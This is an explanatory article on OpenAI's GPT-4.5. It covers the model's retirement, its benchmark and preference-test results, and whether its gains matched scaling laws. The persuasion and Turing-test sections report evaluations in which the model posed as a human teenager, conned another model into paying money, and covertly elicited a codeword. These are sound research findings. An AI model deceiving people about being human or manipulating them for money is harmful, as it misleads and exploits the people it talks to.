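| May 28, 2026 | | Retirement notice |
| June 26, 2026 | | Removal |

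OpenAI announced the model's withdrawal from the API 46 days after launch, and developers had access for 137 days in all. OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but it can withdraw a preview with as little as two weeks' notice. GPT-4.5 was a preview, so the three months' notice its users received was generous by that standard.

OpenAI recommended GPT-4.1 as the replacement, which it had launched the day it gave notice. A spokesperson told TechCrunch, in comments reprinted by Ammon News, that GPT-4.1 offered "similar or improved performance" in key areas at a much lower cost, and that OpenAI wanted to prioritize building future models. The second reason suggests that GPT-4.5 was using chips OpenAI wanted for its own research. OpenAI had hinted at this conflict in GPT-4.5's launch post, which mentioned balancing support for current models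 against building new ones.

Developers objected to the withdrawal in a 2025 thread on OpenAI's own forum. OpenAI had emailed them that GPT-4.1 did better on several benchmarks, and many replied that the benchmarks didn't measure what they used GPT-4.5 for. One man, who used it to teach young people, said no other model was as good at keeping an encouraging tone while marking physics and math answers correctly. He also thought it was the best model for his code, because it kept to his design patterns where others invented their own. He compared the decision to Fender taking away a player's classic guitar because a new one had measured better. Several people asked OpenAI to raise the price instead, and one suggested doubling it.

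Other posts in the thread help explain why OpenAI did not. One developer was sad about the decision but understood it, and said the cost had already made him hesitant to use the model. Another expected the problem to go away at the end of the month, when OpenAI would stop giving developers $75 worth of free tokens a day in return for their prompts. If he was right, some of the enthusiasm came from people who were not paying full price. OpenAI did not say how many developers paid the list price.

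### The disappearance from ChatGPT

In July, OpenAI told API users in its final email that GPT-4.5 would remain available in ChatGPT. Less than four weeks later, on August 7, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and replaced ChatGPT's long menu of models with a single system that chose how to respond. Many subscribers lost access to GPT-4.5. Paying users could still select a model by hand, but the choices OpenAI listed were all versions of GPT-5.

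OpenAI partly reversed this within five days. On August 12 it restored GPT-4o for everyone on a paid plan and added a setting to show several other older models. GPT-4.5 stayed in ChatGPT, but only for Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month. "4.5 is only available to Pro users due to GPUs," OpenAI wrote. Plus subscribers lost access to the model, which they had first received a week late for the same reason.

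GPT-4.5 stayed in ChatGPT longer than most of the models meant to supersede it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 (the recommended replacement for GPT-4.5 in the API) and the original GPT-5 from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. It removed GPT-5.1 in March and GPT-5.2 on June 12. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is retiring this beloved legacy model in June* described GPT-4.5 as the last GPT-4 model still available to ordinary users.

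When OpenAI announced GPT-4.5's retirement on May 28, 2026, it listed the model among older ones with "limited usage". That was probably true, but by then paying users had to find it in the model settings, and OpenAI had been restricting access since its release to save chips. The low usage is therefore a poor measure of how many people would have chosen the model if it had cost less to run.

OpenAI gave users 30 days' notice, compared with 90 for the reasoning model o3, which it was retiring at the same time. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list June 27 as the last day, exactly 30 days after the announcement. The ChatGPT release notes list June 26 and include an entry from that day confirming that GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so the earlier date is better supported. Users could continue old GPT-4.5 conversations with GPT-5.5.

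## Was GPT-4.5 better in ways that benchmarks miss?

Many of the developers who objected to losing GPT-4.5 told OpenAI that the benchmarks did not measure what they used the model for. Altman had made a similar point at launch. If they were right, the extra pretraining may have improved the model more than its scores in math, science and coding indicate.

Admirers claimed that GPT-4.5 knew more than earlier models, made fewer things up, wrote better and understood people's feelings better. There is strong evidence that it knew more, and decent evidence that it wrote better. It is much harder to tell how much of the improvement in writing and manner came from pretraining, because OpenAI changed its post-training methods at the same time.

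### Knowledge

SimpleQA is an OpenAI test of factual questions that are easy to state but hard to answer. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 got 62.5 percent right, compared with 47 percent for o1 and 38.2 percent for GPT-4o. The small reasoning model o3-mini, which was far ahead of GPT-4.5 at math, got only 15 percent.

One would expect this kind of gain from a larger pretraining run, because a larger model can store more of the facts that appear only a few times in the training text. Reasoning for longer doesn't help much with facts the model never learned.

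But SimpleQA is a benchmark, and OpenAI published the result on launch day, so this isn't an improvement that benchmarks missed. Critics could see it and still think it mattered less than the math and coding scores.

The advantage also mostly disappears on multiple-choice questions. When OpenAI tested its models on 1,520 such questions about hazardous biology, GPT-4.5 got 85 percent right, while o1 and o3-mini each got 86 percent. On 222 multiple-choice questions about nuclear engineering, GPT-4.5 again did about as well as o3-mini. A reasoning model may be able to rule out wrong options, and it may know a technical subject well but few of the obscure facts in SimpleQA. GPT-4.5's clearest advantage was therefore in recalling isolated facts without help, which is useful, although a cheaper model with a search tool can look many of them up.

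### Fewer hallucinations, but hardly fewer guesses

A model hallucinates when it states something false as if it were true. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.5 hallucinated on 37.1 percent of all questions, compared with 44 percent for o1 and 61.8 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 answered 62.5 percent correctly and left the remaining 0.4 percent unanswered.

GPT-4.5 answered almost every question, even when it lacked the knowledge to answer correctly. Its share of wrong answers was 24.7 points lower than GPT-4o's, and its share of right answers was 24.3 points higher. The hallucination rate fell almost entirely because GPT-4.5 answered more questions correctly, rather than because it declined more often.

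The pattern is more striking on PersonQA, a set of questions about people that OpenAI also used. The table gives OpenAI's figures for both tests, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0% | 100% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% |
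| SimpleQA | o3-mini | 15% | 80.3% | 4.7% | 94% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.5 | 62.5% | 37.1% | 0.4% | 99% |
| PersonQA | GPT-4o | 28% | 52% | 20% | 72% |
| PersonQA | o1 | 55% | 20% | 25% | 44% |
| PersonQA | GPT-4.5 | 78% | 19% | 3% | 86% |

(The PersonQA calculation assumes that OpenAI counted both rates over all questions, as it evidently did for SimpleQA.)

The last column is the better measure of whether a model declines questions it can't answer correctly, because learning more facts doesn't by itself improve the score. On PersonQA, GPT-4.5 did worst of the three by this measure, even though it had the lowest hallucination rate. o1 answered far fewer questions correctly, but it declined to answer more than half of the rest. If GPT-4.5 had declined at the same rate, its hallucination rate would have been about 10 percent instead of 19.

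Testers have since paid more attention to this distinction. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, added to its main index a test of how well models recall facts without guessing.

Users still benefited from GPT-4.5's lower hallucination rate, because they got fewer false answers. But on questions as hard as SimpleQA's, more than a third of its answers were wrong, and it almost never declined the questions it was likely to miss.

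### Did people prefer its answers?

OpenAI had testers compare answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. The testers preferred GPT-4.5 on 63.2 percent of professional queries, 57.0 percent of everyday queries and 56.8 percent of creative ones. The lead was smallest on creative queries, even though GPT-4.5's admirers thought it was best at creative work. OpenAI did not say in its launch post how many testers or queries it used.

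These leads look small, but so did earlier ones. Testers had preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 only about 70 percent of the time. One way to compare such results is to convert each win rate p into rating points, as in chess:

rating difference = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

GPT-4's 70 percent equals 147 points. GPT-4.5 gained 94 points for professional queries, 49 for everyday ones and 48 for creative ones, or between a third and two-thirds of GPT-4's gain. That's roughly what one might expect from half a generation. GPT-4o was much better than the original GPT-4, so the full improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was probably larger.

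But GPT-4o won four of Karpathy's five public polls. He used amusing prompts and posted each pair of answers on X without saying which model had written which. People had eight hours to vote before he identified the models, according to his announcement in Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price*. The Algorithmic Bridge reported GPT-4.5's shares of the vote as 56, 43, 35, 35 and 36 percent, which average 41 percent.

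Five prompts are very few, and adding voters doesn't fix that, because each poll still tests only one pair of answers. If GPT-4.5 had a 57 percent chance of winning each poll, it would still lose at least four out of five about 11 percent of the time. The polls are weak evidence that people liked GPT-4.5 less, but they make it hard to believe that it was obviously better at humor and creativity.

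Karpathy called the result awkward. He suggested that voters with poor taste might have outnumbered those with good taste, that he and other admirers might be "hallucinating things", that his examples might not have been very good, or that the sample was too small. He still found GPT-4.5 more inventive and laughed more at its jokes. He said he would wait for the larger comparison on LM Arena.

### A month in first place

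On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LM Arena), visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. GPT-4.5 entered the ranking in first place in early March 2025, with about 3,200 votes (Sharma, 2025, *GPT 4.5 Becomes #1 on Chatbot Arena!*). It shared first place overall with xAI's Grok 3 and came first in categories including creative writing, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena*.

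At the end of March, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and Geekflare reported that the new version matched or beat GPT-4.5 on Arena at about a tenth of the price. The two models remained nearly tied after more votes. In an October 2025 snapshot of LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, GPT-4.5 had 1441 points and the March version of GPT-4o had 1440, so voters were about equally likely to choose either. The following April, they ranked 37th and 38th in MUFG's *Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026).

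This is probably the best evidence against the idea that GPT-4.5 had some broad quality that people could feel and benchmarks could not capture. OpenAI almost certainly improved GPT-4o through post-training, without anything like another tenfold pretraining run, and this was enough to erase GPT-4.5's lead with Arena's voters. (OpenAI may have used GPT-4.5's own answers to train the new GPT-4o. In that case the larger model deserves some of the credit.)

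Arena is an imperfect measure, though. Karpathy complained that AI companies had begun tuning their models to it. Also, a model that does well in a single exchange may not be the one people prefer to work with for months.

The site's separate ranking for creative writing is kinder to GPT-4.5. On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) placed these OpenAI models as follows among 425 models from all companies:

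| Model | Place in creative writing |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 71 |
| GPT-5.1 (High) | 83 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 112 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 138 |
| GPT-5.2 (High) | 145 |
| o1 | 152 |
| GPT-5 (High) | 163 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 203 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 302 |

("High" refers to the amount of reasoning.)

GPT-4.5 was therefore still ahead of several models that OpenAI released later, including GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had recommended as its replacement. The voters did not know which model they were judging, so the price and publicity can't explain their votes. The votes support the claim that GPT-4.5 wrote unusually well for its time.

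Rank exaggerates the differences between models, however. Only 43 points separated the first model in this ranking from the fifteenth, so the 21 places between GPT-4.5 and the updated GPT-4o may reflect a small difference in score. The gap between GPT-4.5 and the original GPT-4 is much larger, but the May 2024 version of GPT-4o had already closed a good part of it without a tenfold larger training run.

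### Emotional intelligence

OpenAI advertised GPT-4.5's greater "EQ", or emotional intelligence, with an example in which a user has failed a test and is going through a tough time. In about 50 words, GPT-4.5 sympathizes and asks whether the user would like to talk about what happened or have a distraction. The answer OpenAI printed for comparison is a numbered list of six suggestions, starting with an analysis of what went wrong.

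Most people would probably prefer the shorter reply. But the two replies differ most visibly in length and format, which a developer can change with a few examples in post-training or even an instruction in the prompt. OpenAI attributed part of the improvement to post-training. It wrote that its new techniques for training large models on data derived from smaller ones improved GPT-4.5's understanding of nuance and made its conversation more natural.

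Even if GPT-4.5 was better with people, that doesn't show that pretraining was the cause. To find out, OpenAI would have had to give a smaller base model the same post-training and compare the two. It has published no such comparison.

Outsiders also ran a few tests of social skill. Neowin reported that GPT-4.5 came first in the Elimination Game, a tournament in which several models compete at social reasoning, strategy and deception. The largest experiment with human participants was a Turing test.

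### The Turing test

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used a version of Alan Turing's test in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a computer program at the same time. After five minutes, the interrogator decides which is the person. The program passes if interrogators can't do better than chance.

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They analyzed 1,023 games, which lasted a median of eight messages and 4.2 minutes. They tested GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Each language model received a short prompt telling it to convince the interrogator that it was human, along with the rules of the game and some recent news.

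GPT-4.5 and Llama were also tested with a longer prompt that gave them the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture. It included instructions to leave out apostrophes and final periods, use some slang, and keep most replies under five words. The table shows how often interrogators picked the program as the human.

| Program | Without persona | With persona |
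|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | Not applicable |

With the persona, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human almost three times out of four. The rate was 69 percent among the students and 76 percent among the Prolific workers. Jones and Bergen described their study as the first evidence that any system passes a standard three-party Turing test.

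Without the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 was no more convincing than Llama, and not significantly more convincing than ELIZA in either group. The prompt raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 points and Llama's by 18. This suggests that GPT-4.5 was especially good at playing a part written for it, which fits OpenAI's claim that the model was easier to steer.

Jones and Bergen did not try the persona prompt on GPT-4o, so their study can't compare the two models in the condition that mattered most. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 50 of 141 games and GPT-4o won 27 of 125. In a simple test that treats every game as independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about 1 percent of the time. GPT-4.5 was therefore probably more convincing, but GPT-4o might also have done much better with good instructions.

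The test had little to do with GPT-4.5's best-documented strength, its wide knowledge. The persona prompt told the model that it did not have wide knowledge and should not pretend to. Only 12 percent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61 percent included small talk. Interrogators who judged a witness to be human because it lacked some piece of knowledge tended to be right, so a model that showed how much it knew would have been easier to identify as a machine.

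Jones and Bergen don't think a few tricks of style explain the result, since GPT-4.5 had to seem more human than an actual person to win. But style could have that effect if interrogators expect an AI to be polite, wordy and well informed. They may then pick a model posing as a curt teenager who never uses a period over a real person who writes carefully. Something like this happened with ELIZA, which some interrogators took for the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Still, Llama had the same instructions and did much worse, so GPT-4.5 must have contributed more than the style it was told to use.

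### Persuasion

Before release, OpenAI tested persuasion with two games against GPT-4o. In one, MakeMePay, GPT-4.5 played a con artist and GPT-4o played someone who had just received $100. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57 percent of conversations, more often than any other model OpenAI tested. Its strategy was to ask for small amounts, as little as $2 or $3, so it did not collect the most money. Deep research, OpenAI's agent for writing long reports, collected the most, with 21 percent of the total available.

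In MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a secret codeword, such as "crate", without arousing suspicion. GPT-4.5 succeeded 72 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for deep research.

GPT-4.5 clearly beat OpenAI's reasoning models on two benchmarks that call for social skill. These results attracted much less attention than the math and coding scores, perhaps because OpenAI reported them as risks in a safety document. They support the admirers' case that the usual benchmarks gave an incomplete picture.

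The results may not fully carry over to people. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o came from the same company and shared some training methods, so GPT-4.5 may have been good at exploiting weaknesses in GPT-4o that humans don't have. OpenAI also wrote that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion, because real influence campaigns depend on things like personalization, scale and repeated contact, which a short game leaves out.

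### Is "taste" a real difference?

Many admirers responded to the test scores by saying that GPT-4.5 had better taste. This is hard to check, and people can easily imagine such a quality in a model they know is the largest and most expensive available. Altman had also told people before they tried it that there was "a magic to it".

The Algorithmic Bridge went further, arguing that if GPT-4.5 was better, we should expect the public to prefer GPT-4o, since people also prefer bad AI poetry to human poetry. This may be partly right, because popularity and literary quality are different things. But the argument makes the claim that GPT-4.5 was better almost impossible to refute, because either result of a vote would count as support. Karpathy's polls and Arena both relied on whoever chose to vote. In a fairer test, experienced editors would judge the answers without knowing which model wrote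 them.

Sceptics could also point out that nobody had needed to appeal to taste to show that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5. Despite Karpathy's trouble at the hackathon, other users soon collected puzzles that GPT-3.5 failed and GPT-4 solved, whereas with GPT-4.5 people argued about which of two similar, weak jokes was better.

GPT-4.5's improvement was hard to see partly because people usually compared it with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had been improving for months, rather than with the GPT-4 of March 2023. A new model looks less impressive when several others have come out since the last big step. But this also means that much of the improvement since GPT-4 was already available at a far lower price.

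Some users kept asking for GPT-4.5 long after the excitement of the launch had passed, which is a better reply to the charge of suggestion. But people can become attached to a familiar model without preferring its answers in a blind test. Users also protested when OpenAI took away GPT-4o in August 2025, and soon afterward an anonymous developer built a website where they could compare its answers with GPT-5's without knowing which was which. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reports that the results people posted were split.

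Developers' objections to GPT-4.5's removal from the API are harder to dismiss. Those who objected were self-selected, but they may have depended on qualities that users notice only after weeks of use, not in a five-minute chat or when casting a single vote.

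## Were GPT-4.5's gains as large as scaling laws predict?

A larger pretraining run can disappoint because the loss falls less than the scaling law predicts, which would mean either that something went wrong in training or that the law doesn't hold at that size. It can also disappoint because the model's abilities improve less than people had hoped, even though the loss fell as predicted.

In November 2026, OpenAI published loss figures that help distinguish the two cases. They suggest that the loss fell by roughly the predicted amount, but outsiders don't know how much compute each model used precisely enough to rule out a sizable shortfall. Test scores also rose about as much as one could reasonably expect, at least compared with the original GPT-4 rather than GPT-4o.

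### How much more compute did GPT-4.5 get?

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4 or GPT-4.5, so the ratio between them is one estimate divided by another.

In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimates GPT-4's training compute in three ways and gets similar answers. The first uses reports that GPT-4 had 280 billion active parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, that comes to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The second uses other reports that OpenAI ran 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for three months at 33 percent of their peak 312 trillion operations per second, which comes to 2.0 × 10^25. The third multiplies GPT-3's compute by 100, which only assumes that OpenAI followed its usual pattern. The first two use different numbers and agree closely, but both sets of numbers are leaks and may have come from the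 same people. The calculations below use 2.2 × 10^25.

Karpathy's estimate that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute is the closest thing to an inside account, and it fits OpenAI's remark about a new order of magnitude. Interconnects repeated an outside guess that GPT-4.5 had five times as many parameters as GPT-4 and was trained on twice as much text, which also implies ten times the compute. But the same passage suggests that GPT-4.5 had about 600 billion active parameters. With twice GPT-4's reported 13 trillion tokens, that would take 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, only about four times GPT-4's compute. The two guesses are inconsistent, and neither is based on anything OpenAI released.

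The best physical evidence of GPT-4.5's training compute is the hardware OpenAI used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI ran between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. It based the number of chips on a third-party estimate and its own analysis of satellite images of Microsoft's data center in Goodyear, Arizona. An H100 can perform up to about 10^15 operations per second. If OpenAI again achieved 33 percent of that speed, the low ends of both ranges give 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP and the high ends give 4.7 × 10^26, or 5 to 21 times GPT-4's compute. The true range is probably narrower, since the number of chips and the length of the run are unlikely to both be at the same extreme. The geometric mean of the two totals is 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about ten times the figure for GPT-4.

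One estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is much lower. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP gives GPT-4.5 only 6.4 × 10^25 and labels the figure "low-precision". Epoch AI inferred some of the figures in this list, such as the one for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from benchmark scores. If it did the same for GPT-4.5, the figure can't be used to test whether the model's gains fell short of scaling laws, because disappointing scores would have lowered the compute estimate too.

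| Basis of the estimate | GPT-4.5's compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's statement | about 2 × 10^26 | 10 |
| Guessed growth in parameters and text | about 2 × 10^26 | 10 |
| 600 billion active parameters, 26 trillion tokens | 9.4 × 10^25 | 4 |
| Number of chips and length of the run | 1.0 × 10^26 to 4.7 × 10^26 | 5 to 21 |
| Low-precision list entry | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3 |

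The best single estimate is 10, but anything from about 4 to 20 is plausible. These figures cover only the final training run, not the experiments that came before it.

### What the GPT-4.5 team said

In April 2025, OpenAI released a recorded conversation between Altman and three people who had worked on GPT-4.5. They said they had set out to build a model ten times smarter than GPT-4 and thought they had succeeded, measured in "effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were extra compute. A model has ten times GPT-4's effective compute if matching it with GPT-4's methods would take ten times GPT-4's compute.

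Taken literally, this means that the loss fell to about where GPT-4's scaling curve predicted. But if GPT-4.5 used ten times the raw compute, two years of better methods should have raised its effective compute to well over ten times GPT-4's. Either the raw increase was smaller, the new methods added little, or the team was speaking loosely. The last is most likely, since this was a casual conversation. The team gave no loss figures and had an interest in describing its own project as a success.

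According to a summary by Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, the GPT-4.5 team relied on loss more than on benchmarks, because models trained on the internet have often seen the test questions or close variants of them. OpenAI therefore tested GPT-4.5 on text it was sure the model had never seen, especially its "monorepo", the single repository in which the company keeps its code.

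### The loss figures OpenAI published

Nineteen months later, Pachocki published a chart of the loss of OpenAI's base models on held-out internal code. The values for the models up to GPT-4.5 appear in a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026). OpenAI did not specify the base of the logarithm, so the perplexities below assume the natural logarithm, as is usual in machine learning.

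| Model | Date | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 0.986 | 2.68 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.913 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 0.909 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |

Perplexity is much lower here than in the Chinchilla examples because code is more predictable than prose.

GPT-4.5's larger training run clearly produced a better predictor. OpenAI's improvements to its models between March 2023 and May 2024 lowered the loss by 0.009, and GPT-4.5 then lowered it by another 0.028. OpenAI didn't release a model with a lower loss until 2026.

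The loss fell by 0.073 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by 0.037, about half as much, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The two steps may have involved different increases in compute, so this doesn't establish that the return on compute halved. Pachocki's chart has only dates on its horizontal axis, and Raschka wrote that he would love to see the same plot with training FLOP there instead.

Comparing GPT-4.5's gain with GPT-4's requires knowing GPT-3.5's compute, which OpenAI has not published. GPT-3.5 might have used about as much as GPT-3, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or it might have used up to ten times that, as the ".5" in its name suggests. With the lower figure, GPT-4 used 73 times GPT-3.5's compute, and the loss fell by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in compute. That is almost the same as the 0.037 for GPT-4.5, if GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute. With the higher figure, GPT-4 used only 7.3 times GPT-3.5's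 compute, and the loss fell by 0.084 for each tenfold increase, more than twice the rate for GPT-4.5.

Even a perfectly successful run should have brought a smaller drop than an equal step before it, however, because each tenfold increase removes a fixed share of a shrinking reducible loss. The Chinchilla formula shows how much smaller. If GPT-4 had k times the compute of GPT-3.5, and GPT-4.5 had m times the compute of GPT-4, then

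(drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5) / (drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4) = (1 − m^−0.154) / (k^0.154 − 1)

The irreducible loss, which nobody outside OpenAI knows for this code, cancels out. Multiplying the ratio by the observed 0.073 gives the drop that the formula predicts for GPT-4.5:

| GPT-3.5's compute (FLOP) | GPT-4.5 had 4 times GPT-4's compute | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 | 0.015 | 0.023 | 0.029 |
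| 1 × 10^24 | 0.023 | 0.036 | 0.044 |
| 3 × 10^24 | 0.039 | 0.061 | 0.075 |

The actual drop was 0.037, which is almost exactly the prediction in the middle of the table and larger than predicted across the top row. It matches the bottom row only if GPT-4.5 had about four times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4.5 had ten times the compute, the drop was about 60 percent of that row's prediction, and if it had 20 times, about half.

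This test is rough. The exponent, 0.154, comes from ordinary text and models of 2022. The corrected fit of the Chinchilla data gives about 0.18, which lowers the middle prediction only from 0.036 to 0.033. The formula also assumes that developers split their compute well between parameters and text. GPT-3's developers didn't, and if GPT-3.5 inherited the problem, part of the drop to GPT-4 came from fixing it. OpenAI could make that correction only once, so the table would predict too large a drop for GPT-4.5.

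Still, nothing in the figures suggests that scaling had stopped working. In the worst plausible case, the run delivered around half the gains that scaling laws predicted.

### What could distort the comparison?

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 2 percent fewer tokens, each token covers a little more code and is a little harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is equally good. Measured per GPT-4 token, GPT-4.5's loss would then be about 0.858 instead of 0.876, and the drop from GPT-4 would be 0.055 instead of 0.037, which would turn an ordinary result into an excellent one. The drop of 0.028 from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 is more reliable, since both models came after the change.

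OpenAI also acknowledges that it had only a small amount of held-out code. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artifact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this. A small sample matters less for comparing models than for judging any one of them, because all the models predict the same code, and if it's easy for one, it's probably easy for the others.

A test on code alone can also misstate how much a model improved overall. Newer models have generally trained on more code, so their loss on code can fall even if they predict other text no better. If OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on a larger share of code than GPT-4, the chart overstates its overall improvement. But the chart may instead understate it. Bloomberg's sources blamed the model's early trouble with programming partly on a shortage of code, and its best-documented improvement was in factual knowledge, which a test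 on OpenAI's own software would barely measure.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the loss of the base models behind 19 downloadable reasoning models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, and the paper's conclusions hardly changed when he switched from one to another, so code is a reasonable stand-in for text in general. But the models date from January 2025 to July 2026, and a strong correlation among them doesn't guarantee that loss on code is a fair measure of an unusually large model from outside the group.

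Training methods also improved between releases, and the table above attributes all of that improvement to compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o was trained with between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, in the same range as GPT-4, yet its loss was 0.009 lower than GPT-4's. By that measure, OpenAI could have got about a quarter of the drop in loss from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 without a tenfold larger run.

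Better methods also helped with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, though, so both steps should be credited for them. tmychow assumes they are worth a factor of four in compute each year. GPT-4 came out one year after the GPT-3.5 measurement, and GPT-4.5 almost two years after GPT-4. Applying that rate to both intervals raises the middle prediction from 0.036 to 0.040, still close to the actual 0.037.

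### The test scores

OpenAI published GPT-4.5's results on six standard tests in its launch post, alongside those of GPT-4o and of o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (math) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (coding) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
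| MMMLU (many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| MMMU (text and images) | 74.4% | 69.1% | Not given |

GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. AIME is a difficult math competition for American high-school students. In SWE-bench Verified, a model fixes real problems in open-source software, and in SWE-Lancer it attempts freelance programming jobs with real prices.

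GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, but the size of the gain varied. It cut the share of wrong answers by 38 percent on GPQA and 30 percent on AIME, but the share of failures on SWE-bench Verified by only 11 percent. Its SWE-bench score rose by seven points, though it cost at least 15 times as much to use. Its AIME score almost quadrupled but was still far below that of a small reasoning model.

o3-mini led GPT-4.5 by 23 points on one of the two coding tests, SWE-bench Verified, but on the other, SWE-Lancer, GPT-4.5 did work worth $186,125 and o3-mini did work worth $89,625. OpenAI marks the coding scores as its best internal results, so they may also depend on how well the company had set up each model. GPT-4.5's success on SWE-Lancer fits reports from Scott Wu's company and some developers that it was better at practical coding than its reputation suggested.

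### Why GPT-4o is the wrong baseline

Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o can't show what ten times more pretraining achieves, because OpenAI had already improved many other parts of GPT-4o's training. The comparison still makes sense for a buyer.

tmychow estimates that GPT-4o and one of Anthropic's mid-sized models of 2024 were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4, yet as good or better. The post attributes this to several changes made late in training or after it. Developers had begun to finish pretraining with higher-quality data and longer documents. They also fine-tuned models on examples that other models had written, and made more use of human and AI feedback.

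There is no published comparison of base models given identical post-training, so tymchow used an indirect method. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models in 2024, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They came out within eight months, so their training methods should be fairly similar, and most of the difference in their scores should come from compute. tmychow fitted a trend relating the models' benchmark scores to their pretraining compute, then extended it to ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the trend predicted, or better.

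This is useful evidence that the scores were not abnormally low. It can't isolate the effect of pretraining, because GPT-4.5 also had newer post-training than the Llama models. A reader made this point in a comment on the post and added that developers may have aimed their newer post-training more directly at the tests. The extrapolation also depends on the estimate that compute increased tenfold. If it actually increased 20-fold, the trend would predict higher scores for GPT-4.5.

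### What does a generation's worth of progress look like?

Many people expected GPT-4.5 to deliver half of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but it is hard to translate that into a test score. When Epoch AI compared the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, it could not use the same benchmarks for both, because by the time GPT-5 came out, models had nearly full marks on most of the tests that GPT-3 could do at all. Epoch AI therefore chose tests that were widely cited in each period, especially ones the earlier model had struggled with, and found large percentage-point gains in both generations.

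A comparison like this favors large gains, because a new model has plenty of room to improve if researchers pick tests that the old one does badly on. Epoch AI calls its approach naive and notes that raising a score from 90 to 95 percent may be harder than raising it from 50 to 55.

METR's "time horizon" is one of the few measures that cover GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5. It is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take people, that a model completes 50% of the time. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's.

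GPT-5 thus improved on GPT-4 by close to a full generation, even though OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. Much of that progress would have been hidden if Epoch AI had compared GPT-5 with the best model of a few months earlier, as people did with GPT-4.5. The result also shows why the pattern of earlier GPT releases was a poor guide to what GPT-4.5 could do. The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came from both more compute and better methods, including better post-training, but users never saw how much each had contributed. They attributed the whole jump to scale, so they expected scale alone to produce one half as large in GPT-4.5.

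### Why a lower loss doesn't buy a fixed number of points

A drop of 0.037 in loss means that GPT-4.5 gives the average token of OpenAI's code a probability about 3.8 percent higher than GPT-4 does. These small advantages multiply, so over a passage of 100 tokens, GPT-4.5 would typically give the actual text a probability about 40 times higher.

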